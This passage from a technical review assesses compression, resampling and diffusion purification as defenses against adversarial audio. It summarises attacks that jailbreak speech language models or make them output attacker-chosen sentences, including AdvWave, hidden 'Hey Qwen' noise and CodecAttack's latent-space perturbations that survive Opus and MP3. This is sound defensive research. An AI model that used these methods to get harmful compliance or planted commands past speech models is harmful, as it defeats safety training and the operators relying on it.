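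Against 50 rounds of JPEG compression, an attack at 8/255 was much stronger when it differentiated through a single round, which left accuracy at 7.10%, than when it differentiated through all 50, which left 67.92%. Xiao and Zheng had found that BPDA rarely beat more than four rounds of their own iterative defense, but an attacker who approximated fewer rounds might have done better there too. The same shortcut might work on a neural speech codec with many codebooks if the attacker took gradients through only the first few.

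So the abstract's claim that the robustness "is not due to gradient masking" is too strong. The tests make it unlikely that masking explains the whole difference between high and low realism, but 19.22% is only an upper limit on CRDR's accuracy at 4/255.

There is also some evidence that the codec does not remove much of the perturbation. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 already robust classifiers, and accuracy fell in every case, with or without an attack. At 4/255, the best classifier dropped from 70.66% to 66.76%. If CRDR removed much of the perturbation, it should have helped these classifiers as well. They suggest that compression discards features the classifiers rely on, or that the classifiers are fitted to uncompressed images and to the kind of noise that PGD produces.

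### AudioPure

Diffusion models offer another way to rebuild an input. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, and a defender can use it to clean a recording. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, call their version AudioPure. It first mixes the recording with random noise,

x(t*) = √ᾱ · x_adv + √(1 − ᾱ) · z

where z is Gaussian noise and ᾱ, which is slightly below 1, sets how much of the recording remains. The noise is meant to drown the perturbation. DiffWave, a diffusion model for waveforms, then removes the noise, and the classifier receives the result.

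DiffWave's full process has 200 steps, but AudioPure uses only the last three by default. Wu and colleagues trained a second diffusion model on spectrograms, with noise variances that rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, three steps would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024, which is 12 times the main perturbation budget of 0.002.

The AudioPure experiments used one-second recordings of the spoken digits 0 to 9. The table shows accuracy in percent. The PGD attacks took 100 steps and had access to the whole system, including the defense. In the first PGD column, each sample could change by at most 0.002. In the second, the L2 norm of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared samples) could be at most 0.253. FAKEBOB uses only the system's outputs.

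| Defense | Clean | PGD, cap per sample | PGD, cap on L2 norm | FAKEBOB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Median smoothing | 100 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Downsampling | 99 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| Diffusion on spectrograms | 99 | 71 | 49 | – |
| AudioPure | 97 | 84 | 84 | 86 |

More noise helps against larger perturbations but destroys more of the speech. With ten diffusion steps, accuracy stayed between 63% and 68% as the attacker's budget rose from 0.002 to 0.016. The loss of speech probably limited accuracy there, since the budget made so little difference. With five steps, Wu and colleagues still measured 42% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, where the distortion is obvious, but 0% at 0.05.

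AudioPure uses random noise, so the attacker should average over several draws of it. Wu and colleagues tried this and found that more draws barely helped the attack, and that accuracy stopped falling after about 70 PGD steps. These checks are useful, but they don't show that the gradients were accurate, because an attack can also plateau when its gradients are wrong.

### What survives without a gradient

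One of AudioPure's tests uses randomized smoothing, in which the system classifies many noisy copies of a recording and takes a vote. The margin of the vote gives an L2 norm below which no perturbation changes the answer, apart from a small chance of sampling error. This result doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, and hidden gradients can't affect it.

A perturbation that changes each of 16,000 samples by 0.002 has an L2 norm of 0.002 × √16,000 = 0.253, so a guarantee up to an L2 norm of 0.5 covers every perturbation in the main test. AudioPure correctly classified 35% of the recordings with this guarantee, which is evidence that no perturbation within the test's budget would cause an error on those recordings.

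However, a classifier trained on noisy recordings reached 33% at the same norm without a diffusion model. Most of the guarantee at this budget therefore comes from adding noise and voting, not from rebuilding the audio. The diffusion model helps more against larger perturbations. At an L2 norm of 1.5, the result is 13% with it and 3% without it. The guarantee doesn't extend to the 84% result, because the smoothed system differs from the one in the table above. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, removes it in a single step, and votes over 100,000 copies.

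### How attacks on image purification fell short

Wu and colleagues computed their gradients with the adjoint method. Ordinary back-propagation stores every intermediate step of the denoising process, which takes a lot of memory. The adjoint method avoids this by solving a second differential equation that runs backwards from the output. It's exact in theory, but errors from the numerical solver end up in the gradient.

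DiffPure, the image defense on which AudioPure builds, had been tested in the same way. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked it and four other defenses again. They back-propagated directly through the defense where memory allowed, and otherwise through a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

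| Defense | BPDA | Adjoint method | Lee and Kim's attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | – | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | – | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | – | 0.00% |

For DiffPure, the better gradient alone accounts for a drop of more than 27 points. Lee and Kim also found a case where the adjoint method made a harmful defense look helpful. Under an adjoint attack, a classifier with a defense called SODEF had an accuracy of 57.76%, higher than its 53.69% without the defense. Under direct back-propagation, accuracy with SODEF was only 49.28%.

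Weak attacks can also mislead designers choosing between versions of a defense. GDMP steers the denoising so that the output stays similar to the input. Steering by one similarity measure raised accuracy on clean images and hardly changed accuracy under BPDA (74.02%, against 75.23% without steering). Under Lee and Kim's attack, accuracy was 6.88% with steering and 38.44% without.

BPDA does badly against diffusion models for the same reason that it does badly against neural speech codecs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images. It also found that they rarely restore the original response and more often suppress or redirect the perturbation.

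A later attack in *ADBM* (2024) computes the full gradient through DiffPure by recomputing intermediate steps instead of storing them. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack that uses smooth, low-frequency changes, reduced a DiffPure variant to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This result isn't comparable with those in the table because DiffBreak limits how different the image looks instead of capping the change to each pixel. The result suggests that purifiers do poorly against perturbations that resemble natural data. The equivalent for audio would be a perturbation shaped like speech.

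AudioPure's 84% should therefore be checked with the test that Lee and Kim used on DiffPure. The test should take fairly little compute, because AudioPure has only three denoising steps to differentiate through, and Lee and Kim differentiated through up to 20 on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory. Their DiffPure result can't be used to predict how far AudioPure's 84% would fall, since solver errors may be larger or smaller over three steps.

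Newer work on audio hasn't always adopted the stronger attack. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests its defense with the identity gradient and expectation over transformation, because differentiating through the denoising process takes a lot of compute. Räber and colleagues needed two days on two high-end graphics cards to attack Lee and Kim's improved defense on 64 ImageNet images. But an evaluation that skips the full gradient through the denoising process can only show that the defense resists a weaker attack.

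### From images to speech codecs

The image results make neural speech codecs look somewhat more promising as defenses than JPEG's failure would suggest. Many of these codecs are trained for realism, which their developers call sound quality. EnCodec's discriminator and distortion penalties correspond to the β and λ terms, and the final version of Mimi, trained only against its discriminator, is near the high-realism end. If realism protects speech recognizers as it seems to protect image classifiers, Mimi should keep some protection at small perturbation budgets, even against an attacker who uses its encoder and decoder gradients well.

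Realism may be less useful for speech than for images, because an invented consonant can turn one word into another, while invented texture rarely changes what object an image shows. A codec that turned "fifteen" into a natural-sounding "fifty" would lose no realism, since realism does not depend on whether the output matches the input. An attacker who shifts a few codes could therefore make the codec produce clear speech with the wrong words, which the recognizer would transcribe accurately.

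AudioPure's digit dataset doesn't test this risk well either, because the classifier only chooses among ten words. On a second dataset, with four keywords and clips of varying length, accuracy under a 10-step attack was 61%, compared with 89% on the digits.

The equivalent of the CRDR experiment would be to train one speech codec twice, with a strong and a weak discriminator but the same bitrate and codebooks, and attack both versions for hundreds of steps with gradients through the encoder and decoder. The comparison by Prescott and colleagues can't isolate the discriminator's effect, even with SoftVQ-PGD, because EnCodec, DAC and Mimi differ in frame rate, codebook design and training, and any of these could explain why one protects a recognizer better than another.

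## Compression tested against ordinary attacks on speech language models

An attacker has more to gain from a speech language model than from a speech recognizer, because the model responds to speech instead of only transcribing it. The attacker may try to make the model obey a command that nobody spoke, or to jailbreak it, which means getting it to answer a harmful request that its safety training should make it refuse. Most tests of compression and resampling against these attacks are non-adaptive, like the early tests on recognizers.

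### Three defenses against one noise

Sadasivan and colleagues tried three defenses against the noise that makes Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen". The noise lasts four seconds, peaks at 0.1 and contains no speech. They tested the original file, as if the attacker had uploaded it, and an iPhone recording of a laptop playing the noise aloud.

Their first defense changed the sampling rate by a factor between 0.4 and 1.4. The second was spectral gating, which estimates a noise level for each frequency and turns down anything below it. The third was resynthesis with EnCodec. The table gives the attack success rate.

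| Defense | Setting | Original noise | Phone recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling | × 0.4 and × 0.6 | 0% | 0% |
| | × 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| | × 1.0 (unchanged) | 100% | 100% |
| | × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| | × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral gating | 100% reduction | 70% | 0% |
| | 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec | 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| | 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec stopped the attack in nine of its ten tests. The exception is the highest bitrate, where EnCodec copies its input most closely.

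As in the paper's other targeted tests, each percentage in the table presumably comes from only ten outputs, which Qwen2-Audio generated from the same file with different random seeds. If so, the whole table is based on one noise and one recording of it. A noise that worked one time in ten would still score 0 out of 10 about 35% of the time, and an attacker who could play it twenty times would probably succeed at least once.

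Sadasivan and colleagues chose these defenses because they had not trained the noise to withstand them. They had trained it against rotation in time, added random noise, and SpecAugment, which blanks out randomly chosen frequency bands. Gating was the weakest of the three defenses and the most similar to this training, since it also silences parts of the spectrum.

The resampling results are hard to interpret. Raising the sampling rate by a factor of 1.2 and then returning to 16 kHz would lose almost nothing, yet the resampling defense took the phone recording from 100% to 0%. The software probably never returned the audio to 16 kHz, so Qwen2-Audio received a slower, lower-pitched version of the noise. In that case the test measured sensitivity to playback speed, and the same defense would distort ordinary speech. Sadasivan and colleagues didn't measure how any of the three defenses affects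 normal recordings.

Their experiment with the laptop and phone supports their warning that an informed attacker could get past these defenses. Noise trained without altered audio never worked after passing through the air. Training with rotation, alone or combined with random noise, also gave a 0% success rate. Rotation with SpecAugment gave 70%, and all three together gave 100%. The loudspeaker, room and phone microphone therefore stopped the attack as completely as EnCodec did until the researchers trained the noise on roughly the right kind of distortion. They did not try training the noise against EnCodec.

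### Mild transformations against jailbreaks

In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested simple waveform transformations as baselines for their own defense. They converted 520 harmful requests to speech with a text-to-speech system and attacked four models: Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni. A language model judged whether each jailbreak succeeded.

Three of the six attacks add computed sound to the request. AdvWave appends about 2.8 seconds of noise. A variant, AdvWave-P, spreads a perturbation with a budget of 0.03 over the whole request. In the tests on Whisper, listeners could plainly hear the perturbation at a smaller budget. The third attack puts the same computed prefix before every request. The other three attacks instead change the wording of the request or the text that accompanies it.

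The baseline closest to compression is downsampling from 16 to 14 kHz and back, which removes only the frequencies between 7 and 8 kHz. Jin and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and smoothing over a window of two samples. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four models.

| Attack | No defense | Added noise | Smoothing | Downsampling |
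| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computed noise after the request (AdvWave) | 53.5% | 15.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Perturbation over the request (AdvWave-P) | 68.5% | 22.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |
| One computed prefix for all requests | 29.3% | 15.4% | 20.5% | 11.1% |
| Rewording over repeated queries | 39.1% | 35.5% | 34.1% | 35.9% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.2% | 42.9% | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| Harmful examples in the text prompt | 18.3% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 17.5% |

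Downsampling cut the average success rate of the three computed attacks from 50.4% to 24.6%, and that of the other three from 32.9% to 32.0%.

Removing the top eighth of the spectrum surprisingly halved the success of the computed attacks, probably because they have the same fragility that non-adaptive tests on recognizers had already shown. AdvWave stops searching as soon as its loss falls below a threshold, which leaves little margin for later changes to the audio. Random noise removes nothing from the signal, yet it worked better than downsampling against both versions of AdvWave.

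The benefit also depends heavily on the model. Downsampling reduced AdvWave's success rate from 86.4% to 10.6% on Qwen2-Audio but only from 78.1% to 54.2% on LLaMA-Omni. On Lyra-Base, downsampling raised the success rate of the computed prefix from 10.0% to 13.6%.

Downsampling does little harm in normal use. It raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on 500 LibriSpeech clips from 6.85% to 7.85% and lowered a rating of its answers to ordinary spoken questions from 6.25 to 5.85 out of 10. On the other three models, the rating changed by only 0.02. Adding noise raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate more, to 12.14%. Defenses that put safety instructions in the prompt could do even more harm. One of them, a reminder to behave responsibly, raised the model's word error rate to 33.12%. Jin and colleagues suspect that it made the model refuse harmless transcription tasks.

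### What happened when the attacker adapted

Jin and colleagues then ran AdvWave on LLaMA-Omni with each defense included in the attacker's search. This is easy for downsampling and smoothing because both are linear. The attack now succeeded more than 70% of the time against every baseline defense, compared with 78.1% against the undefended model. Downsampling had held the ordinary attack to 54.2%, so it lost most of its benefit.

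Jin and colleagues report that including smoothing or similar transformations in the search for adversarial noise even strengthened the attack. They suggest that the transformations acted as data augmentation, making the noise more robust. Sadasivan and colleagues saw the same effect with SpecAugment.

ALMGuard, the paper's own defense, adds a fixed pattern to the spectrogram, computed to make the model refuse. It held the success rate of ordinary AdvWave to 2.9% on LLaMA-Omni. The adaptive attack succeeded roughly two thirds of the time, only 11.9% below the original attack's rate. That was still the best result of the six defenses, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of strong robustness to adaptive attacks.

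The adaptive test covers only the model on which downsampling had worked least well against AdvWave, so it doesn't show how much of the far larger benefit on Qwen2-Audio would survive an adaptive attack. The attacker's task is no harder on Qwen2-Audio, however, because the gradient through downsampling doesn't depend on the model that receives the audio.

### Requests that need no perturbation

Compression can't defend against a harmful request that is simply spoken, because there is no perturbation to remove and codecs are designed to preserve speech. A codec that garbled harmful requests would garble harmless ones too, because it can't distinguish them by meaning.

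The lower half of the table above fits this reasoning. Persuasive rewording succeeded 41.2% of the time without a defense and between 42.6% and 42.9% with the three transformations. (On Qwen2.5-Omni, downsampling took it from 77.9% to 85.5%, but this attack used only 145 prompts, so the rise may be chance.)

A codec is limited against AdvWave for the same reason. The attacker speaks the harmful request aloud and adds computed noise only to push the model to comply. Even if a codec removed all the noise, the model would still receive the request, and the attack would fail only if the model refused it on its own.

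Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten open models with 100 harmful requests that a speech synthesizer read aloud. With no attack, the models complied with 7.1% of the requests on average. The rate was 22% for Audio Flamingo 3 and zero for Qwen3-Omni. When a language model rewrote the requests as role-play, the average rose to 37.6%.

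Defenses that respond to the words can reduce these success rates. VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper that screens the audio first, cut the success of openly spoken jailbreak instructions from 17.6% to 0.4%. A safety instruction in the prompt cut the success of role-play attacks from 37.6% to 9.7%. Both defenses also raised the share of harmless requests the models refused, from 17.1% without a defense to 30.7% with VoiceShield and 46.1% with the instruction. A codec makes models less useful by causing them to mishear words rather than refuse requests.

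### Compression on the attacker's side

Feng and colleagues also sort published attacks and defenses into a taxonomy, which lists compression as an attack, alongside reverberation, pitch shifting and background music. The cleaning methods it lists as defenses all add Gaussian noise. Feng and colleagues tested two defenses, VoiceShield and the safety instruction, but did not test compression as a defense. They also ran no adaptive white-box attacks.

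One of their attacks does show what codecs do to spoken requests. It makes 20 versions of each recording and counts as successful if any of them gets a harmful answer. One version is the unedited recording. The other 19 have random changes to speed, pitch, loudness, echo and other properties, and most are also compressed with MP3 at 24 or 32 kbps, compressed with Opus at 16 or 24 kbps, or converted to a different sampling rate. If the random choices are uniform, about 17 of the 19 are compressed or resampled.

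The edits left the words intact, with Whisper averaging a 1.9% word error rate on 160 edited clips. Yet the attack success rate rose from 7.1% to 22.3%. The models always chose the most probable next word, so repeating an identical clip would not have helped, and the extra successes must come from the edits.

Feng and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the codecs, so speed, pitch or added noise may account for most of the rise. The rise also varied greatly between models, from 22% to 62% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0% to 1% for Qwen3-Omni. Still, safety training evidently covers some versions of a recording less well than others, and a codec changes which version the model receives. Before relying on a codec, operators should check that the model still refuses harmful requests after resynthesis.

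The operator's codec gives one result per submission, but an attacker can submit as many variants as the service allows, which also weakens any defense that works by chance. Preparing, running and judging the 20 versions took 58.5 seconds per request, compared with 3.3 seconds for the plain request, so the extra time isn't a serious obstacle.

*JALMBench* (2025) is larger, with 12 models, eight attacks and more than 1,000 hours of audio built around 246 harmful requests. Four of the attacks are text jailbreaks read aloud by a speech synthesizer, and the other four originate in audio. Its five defenses are three safety prompts and two filters on the model's output, so it gives no evidence about the benefits or drawbacks of compression. It includes AdvWave only in a form that needs no access to the model's weights. In that form, a synthesizer reads out a reworded request, so the results don't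 show how a codec would handle computed noise.

### Tokenizers as accidental defenses

Some speech language models, including SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice, already contain a quantizer that turns speech into discrete tokens before the language model processes it. *JALMBench* covers all three. Their developers did not add this step for security, but, as with Moshi, an attacker who works from the waveform has to go through the quantizer on every query. Researchers therefore can't run the ordinary non-adaptive test on these models, and a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that they are robust.

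Discrete input may not protect a speech model. Text-only language models have always received discrete tokens, and attackers can still search over those tokens to find suffixes that make the models comply with harmful requests. An attacker can do the same with a speech model, then look for a sound that the tokenizer will turn into the chosen tokens.

Feng and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues attacked SpeechGPT in 2025 with full access to the model, searching for a sequence of speech tokens that would get past its safety training and then synthesizing audio from it. So SpeechGPT's quantizer does not by itself protect the model from an attacker who knows its weights. The synthesis step could have broken the attack, because a tokenizer can assign different tokens to the rebuilt sound, much as Defense-GAN's imperfect projection disrupted attacks on its generator.

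The attack is weaker evidence about hidden commands. In a jailbreak, the attacker supplies the whole recording and usually doesn't care how it sounds. An attacker hiding a command in another person's speech has to produce the right tokens while staying within a perturbation budget, and a quantizer could make that much harder.

*JALMBench* also raises the possibility that models which receive discrete tokens may keep more of their safety training on text. This advantage would not depend on removing perturbations, and it would apply to plainly spoken requests, where compression does nothing. Comparing existing models can't easily test this, because SpeechGPT and Qwen2-Audio differ in their language models and safety training as well as in how they take in sound. A fair test would train the same language model with both kinds of input, as Wang and colleagues did for ordinary background noise,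 and then run adaptive attacks on each version.

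## Attacks on speech language models built to survive compression

EnCodec stopped the noise of Sadasivan and colleagues in nearly every test, but they had not trained that noise to withstand EnCodec. In May 2026, Roh and colleagues published CodecAttack, which is designed to survive compression. The attacker alters an ordinary recording of speech or music so that a speech language model outputs a sentence of the attacker's choice, even after a messaging app or phone network has compressed the file.

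### Searching inside a codec

A codec preserves only what its representation can express, so it discards much of the change when an attacker alters individual audio samples. The attacker can instead alter the representation and decode it, producing audio that a codec is designed to preserve.

CodecAttack adds a perturbation δ to the output z of EnCodec's encoder and decodes the sum into a waveform G(z + δ). It caps the change to each latent value instead of each audio sample. To optimize δ, it passes the waveform through Opus at a random bitrate and then into the speech language model. It backpropagates through the same steps, using the identity gradient for Opus. The attacker delivers the result as an ordinary audio file, without using EnCodec.

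The argument is a reason to expect EnCodec to preserve a change made in its own latent space, but the file is compressed with Opus, MP3 or AAC, which represent sound differently. The search also skips EnCodec's quantizer, the step that discards information. Roh and colleagues don't report testing the finished file against EnCodec resynthesis. Their results therefore apply to classical codecs and don't give a success rate against a neural codec placed in front of a speech language model.

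In 2018, Carlini and Wagner reported adversarial examples that survived MP3 compression, although Roh and colleagues write that no earlier attack had withstood codec compression.

### Results at matched noise

The targets were Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, all open models. The 184 recordings consist of 50 customer calls to a bank's voice agent, 49 job interview answers (25 in English and 24 in Mandarin) and 85 music clips for systems that look for AI-generated or copyrighted songs. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker's sentence appears word for word in the model's output.

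The main comparison uses the 50 bank calls and Qwen2-Audio. A second attack changes the audio samples directly and uses the same expectation over transformation (EOT) across Opus bitrates. Roh and colleagues set the budgets so that both attacks have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 dB. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Bitrate | Opus, latent | Opus, waveform | MP3, latent | MP3, waveform | AAC, latent | AAC, waveform |
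| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 kbps | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 24 kbps | 44% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 kbps | 50% | 16% | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 64 kbps | 80% | 24% | 74% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| 96 kbps | 86% | 22% | 84% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| 128 kbps | 88% | 26% | 88% | 24% | 2% | 0% |
| 192 kbps | 88% | 26% | 90% | 22% | 2% | 0% |

The latent attack succeeds 88% of the time without compression, and Opus at 128 kbps does not reduce that rate. MP3 reduces it only slightly at 96 kbps and above, although the search did not include MP3. Below 64 kbps the attack weakens quickly, and with Opus at 16 kbps it succeeds on only 5 of the 50 recordings. Roh and colleagues give 16 to 192 kbps as the range of real delivery channels, so some of those channels still offer protection.

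The next table shows all three models. Each cell gives two success rates for the latent attack, the first after Opus and the second after AAC, both at 128 kbps.

| Recordings | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank calls (50) | 88% / 2% | 82% / 66% | 48% / 0% |
| Interviews, English (25) | 88% / 8% | 84% / 76% | 36% / 0% |
| Interviews, Mandarin (24) | 29% / 21% | 21% / 21% | 25% / 8% |
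| Music, AI detection (40) | 100% / 85% | 93% / 65% | 98% / 65% |
| Music, copyright (45) | 100% / 89% | 100% / 84% | 100% / 78% |

Roh and colleagues' abstract gives an average success rate of 85.5% on Opus at moderate bitrates. Pooling every attempt at 128 kbps gives 78%, or 86% without the Mandarin recordings, so the abstract's average apparently excludes them.

The attacker needs the weights of the exact model. Perturbations computed for one of the three models did not work on the other two. Roh and colleagues suggest computing them against several models at once but did not try it. A company that runs an open model is much more exposed to this attack than one whose model is secret. The attack counted as successful if the model wrote the attacker's sentence, and no real bank transfer depended on it.

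### How loud the perturbation is

At 5.8 dB, the speech has only about 3.8 times the power of the perturbation, and the perturbation's typical amplitude is about half that of the speech. The perturbations in the speaker recognition tests were much quieter relative to the speech, with signal-to-noise ratios of 31 to 33 dB.

The altered bank calls score 1.69 on PESQ, close to the 1.59 that Prescott and colleagues measured at their largest budget, where the perturbation is plainly audible. The words remain clear, scoring 0.90 on STOI, an intelligibility measure that runs up to 1. On the copyright clips, the average signal-to-noise ratio is 0 dB, so the perturbation has as much power as the music. Roh and colleagues say the altered music would not sound obviously corrupted to a casual listener, but they report no listening test.

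Quieter versions of the attack survive compression much less often. Halving the latent budget raises the ratio on the bank calls to 8.5 dB and PESQ to 2.63, but success after Opus at 64 kbps falls from 80% to 48% on Qwen2-Audio, from 76% to 30% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 40% to 4% on Audio Flamingo 3. Roh and colleagues accept this trade-off and argue that it is unavoidable because a perturbation that survives a codec has to occupy the frequencies that people hear. The trade-off doesn't matter to an attacker who uploads a file that nobody plays, but these results don't show that CodecAttack can hide a command in a recording that people will hear.

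### Why AAC stopped some of the attacks

AAC reduced the latent attack's success rate against Qwen2-Audio from 88% to 2% on the bank calls. The attacker had not prepared for AAC, so the result is non-adaptive and has the same weakness as the early tests on speech recognizers.

Including compression in the attack's search probably would have helped. When Roh and colleagues removed Opus from the search on the AI-detection music, success on uncompressed audio stayed near 100%, but success after Opus at 32 kbps and below fell from up to 60% to zero. Success after AAC at 64 kbps fell from 47.5% to 15%. If including Opus helps that much with AAC, including AAC itself should help more.

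In the same experiment, a latent attack failed completely at low bitrates when its search did not include Opus. The attack needed both the latent space and Opus in the search at those bitrates, which limits Roh and colleagues' claim that codec robustness depends on where the perturbation is applied and not on the optimization.

Their explanation for the AAC failure is that speech, unlike music, has no broad bass to mask the perturbation, so AAC quantizes it away. The Mandarin interviews don't fit this explanation well. They are also speech, but on Qwen2-Audio, five of the seven successful attacks survived AAC at 128 kbps, while on the English interviews only 2 of 25 attempts succeeded after AAC. The Mandarin numbers are small, so they cast doubt on the explanation but don't refute it.

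Roh and colleagues also measured how far AAC moves the output of Qwen2-Audio's audio encoder, as a fraction of the distance the attack had moved it. For the bank calls, the fraction was about 0.10 at 96 kbps and above. The attack still failed even though AAC left most of the displacement in place, which suggests that it failed because the perturbation had little margin, not because AAC removed it.

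### The spectral explanation

Roh and colleagues attribute the latent attack's advantage to its concentration at low frequencies. That attack puts 88.4% of its energy below 4 kHz, where codecs allocate most of their bits, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. Within any one frequency range, Opus preserves the two perturbations about equally well. After compression at 16 kbps, the part of the perturbation below 400 Hz has a similarity of about 0.76 to the original for both attacks, and the part above 4 kHz about 0.3.

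The decoder causes much of this concentration. When Roh and colleagues decoded random changes to the latents, 92% to 93% of the resulting energy also fell below 4 kHz. The adversarial search then moved more of it below 400 Hz. They conclude that the decoder cannot produce high-band energy, which is too strong, since EnCodec does reproduce high-frequency sound. Their calculation used a latent sequence of only three frames.

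This may explain part of the gap at low bitrates, but it can't explain the gap at high ones. The waveform attack has about 79% as much energy below 4 kHz as the latent attack, a difference of 1 dB. At 192 kbps, Opus also has plenty of bits for the higher frequencies, yet the gap is 88% against 26%.

A later study shows how easily such frequency comparisons mislead. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (October 2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues examined AdvWave-P, the jailbreak that spreads a perturbation over a whole request, on Qwen2-Audio. (This group is separate from the two Chen-led teams that worked on speaker recognition.) They divided the spectrum into eight bands and deleted the perturbation from one band at a time. Deleting it from the top band cut the success rate from 76.7% to 5.4%, which makes that band look essential.

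But the ranking of the bands almost exactly matched their ranking by share of the perturbation's energy, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When Chen, Kim and colleagues redrew the bands to have equal width or equal energy, deleting any of them could sharply reduce the attack's success. Removing almost any part of a finished perturbation damages it, so the damage is weak evidence of which bands an attack has to use.

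In a pilot with 20 prompts, they also recomputed perturbations restricted to part of the spectrum. Perturbations restricted to random selections of about half the frequency bins averaged 86% success, but those restricted to one or two whole bands reached at most 40%. An attacker can therefore succeed without using a large part of the spectrum, depending on which part is excluded. For CodecAttack, the direct test would be to rerun the waveform attack with its perturbation confined below 4 kHz. If frequency placement fully explains the difference in success rates, the waveform attack's rate should rise to near 88%.

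### Mimi and DAC

Roh and colleagues repeated the attack with the latent spaces of Mimi and DAC, using 19 of the copyright clips on Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Codec used for the search | No compression | Opus, 16 kbps | Opus, 32 kbps | Opus, 128 kbps | AAC, 128 kbps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EnCodec | 100% | 37% | 63% | 100% | 74% |
| Mimi | 37% | 21% | 47% | 37% | 37% |
| DAC | 37% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 21% |

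Most of the attacks that worked at all kept working after compression, which supports the claim that survival isn't specific to EnCodec. However, the attacks produced the attacker's sentence on only 7 of the 19 clips with each of Mimi and DAC. That is a success rate of 37%, and with so few clips the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 59%.

The budgets weren't equivalent either. Roh and colleagues say they scaled them to a comparable share of each codec's latent values, but by the typical magnitudes they give, the budget is 2% of the latent values for EnCodec, about 124% for DAC and 400% for Mimi. The Mimi perturbation had four times the power of the music after a clean pass through the codec, while the DAC perturbation had about a twenty-fourth of the music's power. DAC's lower success after compression may come from its much quieter perturbation rather than its design.

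Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) reached the same idea separately in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*. They trained a network that produces a perturbation in DAC's latent space in a single pass, in under 7 milliseconds. It made a speaker verification system accept a chosen identity in 99.80% of attempts, compared with 12.43% for PGD, but the PGD baseline was weak because it used ten steps that were each as large as the whole perturbation budget. On one-second spoken commands, a similar network that worked on the waveform had a higher success rate than the latent-space network (93.56% against 77.65%). They report no compression tests, so their results show that attacks in a codec's latent space can be effective but not that they survive a codec.

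### What the waveform comparison can show

Roh and colleagues attribute the gap between 88% and 26% to the latent space alone, because the two attacks share everything else. There are several reasons to doubt this.

The waveform attack's success barely changes with bitrate, from 24% at 64 kbps to 26% at 192 kbps. If Opus were destroying the perturbation, more bits should have helped. This suggests that the attack worked only about a quarter of the time even without compression, but that is a guess, because Roh and colleagues don't report the uncompressed success rate that would settle it. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that waveform attacks on Qwen2-Audio can work, but with short phrases and no speech underneath. Roh and colleagues' baseline may have had trouble producing the sentence even before compression.

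Moreover, every file that the latent attack produces is a waveform, and the difference between that file and the original is a waveform perturbation. A successful perturbation therefore exists in the waveform space at 5.8 dB for 88% of the recordings, and the waveform search failed to find it. (The waveform attack capped each sample, so the cap might have excluded some of these solutions, which can have higher peaks at the same average power.)

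The two attacks also differ in the gradient they follow. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the waveform that enters Opus, computed with the identity gradient, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of EnCodec's decoder. Ignoring the rescaling that the optimizer adds, one step of size η changes the waveform by

- −ηg in the waveform attack
- approximately −ηJJᵀg in the latent attack

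Multiplying by JJᵀ keeps the parts of g that the decoder can express and suppresses the rest. The identity gradient through Opus is wrong for many components, particularly those that Opus rounds away, and the decoder filters out some of these wrong components. Searching in the latent space therefore both restricts the perturbation and removes some of the gradient's errors. It is unclear from the comparison which of these helped.

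### Two explanations for why compression seemed to work

Compression looked effective in many early tests, and there are two possible explanations for why informed attackers struggled against it. One is that harmful perturbations that survive the codec were within reach, but attackers missed them because the gradient through the codec was missing or misleading. The other is that the search space was the problem, because changing individual samples led attackers towards perturbations that the codec discards. In that case, even with a perfect gradient, they would have found few harmful perturbations that survive.

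The accounts make different predictions when an attacker fixes only one of the two problems.

| Attack through the codec | If the gradient was the problem | If the search space was the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples, identity gradient | fails | fails |
| Samples, accurate gradient | succeeds | fails |
| Latents, identity gradient | fails | succeeds |
| Latents, accurate gradient | succeeds | succeeds |

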